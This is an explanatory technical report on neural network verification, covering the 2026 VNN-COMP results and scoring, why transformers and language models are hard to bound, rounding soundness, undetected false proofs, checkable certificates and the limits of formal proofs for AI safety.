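The main track in 2026 had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Ladner and colleagues describe the rules. Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost, and ten of the 13 tools ran on the one with a 24 GB graphics processor. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. Faster answers earn no extra points, but the time limits are short, at 116 seconds per problem for ACAS Xu and 100 seconds for several image benchmarks. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

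| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The organisers conclude, as they did in 2025, that the strongest tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a problem, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what branch and bound adds. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the difference may be due to SuperSimple running on a machine without a graphics processor.

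Vibecheck is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, optimised slopes and mixed-integer solving, with its own branch and bound for graphics processors. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, which won the 2020 competition, came eleventh with 489.3 points.

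The totals from 2025 are not comparable, because that year's main track had only 16 benchmarks and each score depends on the year's best tool. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Results on two benchmarks from 2024 can be roughly compared over a longer period. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties in 2026, while the papers on BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify had reported 125 and 126. On TinyImageNet, it proved 139, while both papers had reported 140. The hardware may differ, but progress on these two benchmarks seems to have nearly stopped. α,β-CROWN still has not solved 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems.

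### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values that vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
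| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The largest network was among the easiest to verify, partly because some of its properties allow only a few pixels to change. The traffic sign networks are far smaller, but no tool proved any property of them, and all 36 solved problems were solved by finding a counterexample. Many of their neurons output only −1 or 1, and no pair of straight lines can closely bound the jump between those values.

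Even networks trained for verification can be hard to verify. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with the interval-based method MTL-IBP. He then gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Data set and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
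| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, or about 35 days of computing in total. These unsolved properties also make it impossible to rank the first two networks. The standard one has the higher certified accuracy, but if every unsolved property is true, the wide network is robust on 74.61% of the images and the standard one on 72.62%. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can verify the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

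Memory is another limit, because verifiers usually keep all the weights and coefficient matrices on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split them between two processors. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. But in deeper networks the method has to bound some hidden neurons by interval propagation, and the output bounds of a six-layer network became looser by about 750 to 790. A second version splits only the weights. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single processor but saves only 34% to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. During branch and bound, the optimised slopes take up most of the memory, and neither version splits them.

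### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and an ordinary feed-forward network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty of verifying transformers to two operations in attention, products of variables and the softmax.

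Attention gives each pair of tokens a score, which is the sum of products xy in which both x and y depend on the input. In an ordinary layer, one factor is a fixed weight, so no relaxation is necessary. Here the verifier needs linear bounds on the product. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

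When x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the lower bound on their product is −x − y − 1. At x = y = 0 this bound is −1, but the product is 0. Each attention score in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, is a sum of 64 such products, so with these ranges the bound on the sum can be too low by 64.

The softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Bounding each weight separately ignores this sum. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, the ranges allow the first and second weights to both be 0.5. But the three lower ends add up to 1, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first exceeds the second by 0.2.

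*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. Suppose the verifier knows an interval for each score and wants the smallest value of Σ cⱼsⱼ, where the sⱼ are the softmax weights. Raising one score pulls the sum towards that score's coefficient. At the minimum, scores with small coefficients are therefore at the upper ends of their intervals, and scores with large coefficients are at the lower ends. The method sorts the coefficients and tries every dividing point between the two groups. No method that knows only the score intervals can give a tighter bound. Even a one-sided bound on attention therefore generally needs upper bounds on some scores and lower bounds on others. The tests used attention models for small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10).

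The blocks also normalise each vector by dividing it by a quantity that depends on the input, and the errors from all these steps accumulate with depth. The vision transformers in the competition avoid much of this because they have only two or three layers, each with three attention heads (parallel attention units), and use a simpler normalisation that divides by fixed numbers.

Text adds another difficulty because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that proofs are practical only for input sets with a structure that a verifier can exploit, such as a formal grammar. Most current work uses input sets that are boxes or other simple shapes around the token vectors.

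### The largest language models bounded so far

Zhang, Huang and colleagues keep the scores as quadratic polynomials of the input instead of relaxing the products. They used this method to re-examine two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated names. On 60 sentences, they let every coordinate of every token vector vary by 0.0005. They could certify that a head's strongest attention stays on the same token in all 60 cases for one head, but in only one case for the other.

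They also report results for all of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), which they believe are the first at that size. On GPT-2 medium (355 million), their method certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 2,700 seconds per sample. Sampling and attacks did not rule out that as many as 90.9% hold.

These results are weaker than they appear, for two reasons. Beyond the first layer, the method approximates the network by a linear function and has to bound the error. Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, but they estimate this error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor (2 for the whole of GPT-2). This isn't a proof, although they found no counterexample in 450 checks. The input sets are also tiny. Radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of one token by another, so the original sentence is the only real text in the set.

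*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses larger models but bounds only one layer at a time. Researchers train small, more readable networks to stand in for parts of a language model, and Ladner and Althoff compute how far such a stand-in can differ from the original. This calculation needs both lower and upper bounds, as certifying a circuit does. Besides GPT-2, they verified stand-ins for four other models with one to two billion parameters.

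They build each input set by replacing words in the text with synonyms and enclosing the resulting vectors at each position in the smallest convex set. For each layer, they run sample sentences up to that point and enclose the results in a new set, because verifiers cannot yet carry the original set through the whole model. The new set may miss values that other points in the original set would produce. To prove something about the whole model, they would have to show that every block's output set fits inside the next block's input set. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the sets they used were still about five times too small.

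Better verifiers alone would not be enough, because the property being checked may be false. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token in 21% of cases.

By comparison, *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) evaluates GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight language model with about 120 billion parameters. This model is about 340 times the size of GPT-2 medium and about 870 times the size of the largest network in the competition.

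### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

The theorems behind bound propagation assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit format common on graphics processors, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A network with a computed lower bound of 0.000001 may therefore have a true minimum that is slightly negative. A verifier can avoid this error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, only PyRAT is described as sound under rounding, and only for calculations on a CPU.

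Even if the verifier rounds carefully, a proof about the network in exact arithmetic may fail for the deployed network when the margin is very small. The deployed network also rounds, and its output can depend on the order of additions and on the hardware.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it missed the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the output must be positive, its true minimum is 0.00005, and the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool could correctly prove the property while another submitted the input that gives the minimum as a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

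The 2026 rules prevent this. A counterexample's input must satisfy the input constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full and overrules any claimed proof. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard program also rounds, so using a fixed version makes borderline decisions repeatable but not necessarily correct.

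### Wrong answers, and why some go unnoticed

The organisers counted 1,135 incorrect results in the main track. Agate, an early prototype, produced 955 of them, and its developer reports a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. These errors do little harm because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. If it had answered "unknown" to those 86, it would have finished third instead of fourth, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

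A false claim of a proof is more dangerous, and it is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT came tenth overall and had ten incorrect results on two other benchmarks. It may have a better method for transformers, or it may have a bug. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

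SobolBox's results show the same weakness in the scoring. The tool evaluates the network at many well-spread points, refines the most extreme ones, and reports a property as true if none of them violates it. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proved properties and gave it full marks on two benchmarks.

Problems with known answers provide a stricter test. One benchmark takes 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and translates them into networks, much as *Reluplex* did for its hardness proof. Another, SoundnessBench, includes problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and their tool's only incorrect result in the main track was on this benchmark. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results on it and Vibecheck had none.

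### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also supply evidence for its answer, which for bound propagation could be the list of cases and the multipliers used in each. For the claim that the running network's output stays above −40, the list contains the four cases from the section on branch and bound, with β = 1.5 in one and β = 3.5 in another. A separate short program can confirm that the cases cover the whole box, add up the inequalities in exact fractions, and obtain a lower bound of −33. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, so users need to trust only the checking program, not the verifier.

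The drawback is that the evidence can be very large. The largest quadrotor proof in the Clip-and-Verify tests had almost 1.5 billion cases, and a checker would have to go through all of them. The competition does not yet require such evidence, but its organisers name it as a long-term goal.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) already uses exact fractions on a small scale. It checks a GPT-2-sized circuit on a fixed list of prompts, one at a time. For each prompt, the circuit reduces to exact numbers or to a linear function of a perturbation added to its final vector. If each coordinate of that vector changes by at most ε, the margin between tokens y and t can fall by at most ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁, where u_y and u_t are the weights that produce their scores. The method uses no relaxation or rounding, but its guarantee covers only the listed prompts and perturbations to the final vector.

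A machine-checked theorem about a method gives less assurance than checking the method's output. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to formalise their proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics. This confirms the theorems, but an error in the code that computed the bounds could still produce incorrect bounds.

### What a correct proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof covers only the chosen inputs and the chosen property. The competition's sentence classifiers, for example, address two safety questions: whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and whether a medical question calls for caution. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, generate paraphrases of a sentence, use a language model to turn each into 30 numbers, and take the smallest box that contains the results. The property to prove is that a small network gives every point in the box the same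 label.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a paraphrase that the designers did not generate may lie outside the box, where the proof says nothing about it. Conversely, a counterexample inside the box may correspond to no sentence at all. The proofs also take the output of the first language model as given.

Casadio and colleagues still see a practical use for such proofs, since a small verified classifier could screen the inputs to a much larger unverified system. Vorobyov and Ilyushin argue more generally that testing is not enough where errors are intolerable, as in avionics and medical diagnosis. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues go much further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), proposing that developers of advanced AI supply a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable,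 and a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A guarantee about the world is therefore only as good as the model of the world behind it, and he considers the most serious threats from AI too complex to model precisely enough. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* criticises the popular shortcut of limiting how much a model's output may change when its input changes. Such limits apply to distances between vectors, while the model's task involves discrete text, and they prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks need. Ladner and Althoff warn that even an accurate stand-in used to look for dangerous behaviour may have no feature for the behaviour that matters, so an auditor would never see it.

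Evidence from current verifiers favours a modest case for proofs. In ACAS Xu, the property is about the advice itself, so a proof addresses the concern fairly directly, as long as the sensors are accurate. For a language model that might help someone cause harm, nobody has yet written down a function f that is positive exactly when the answer is harmless.
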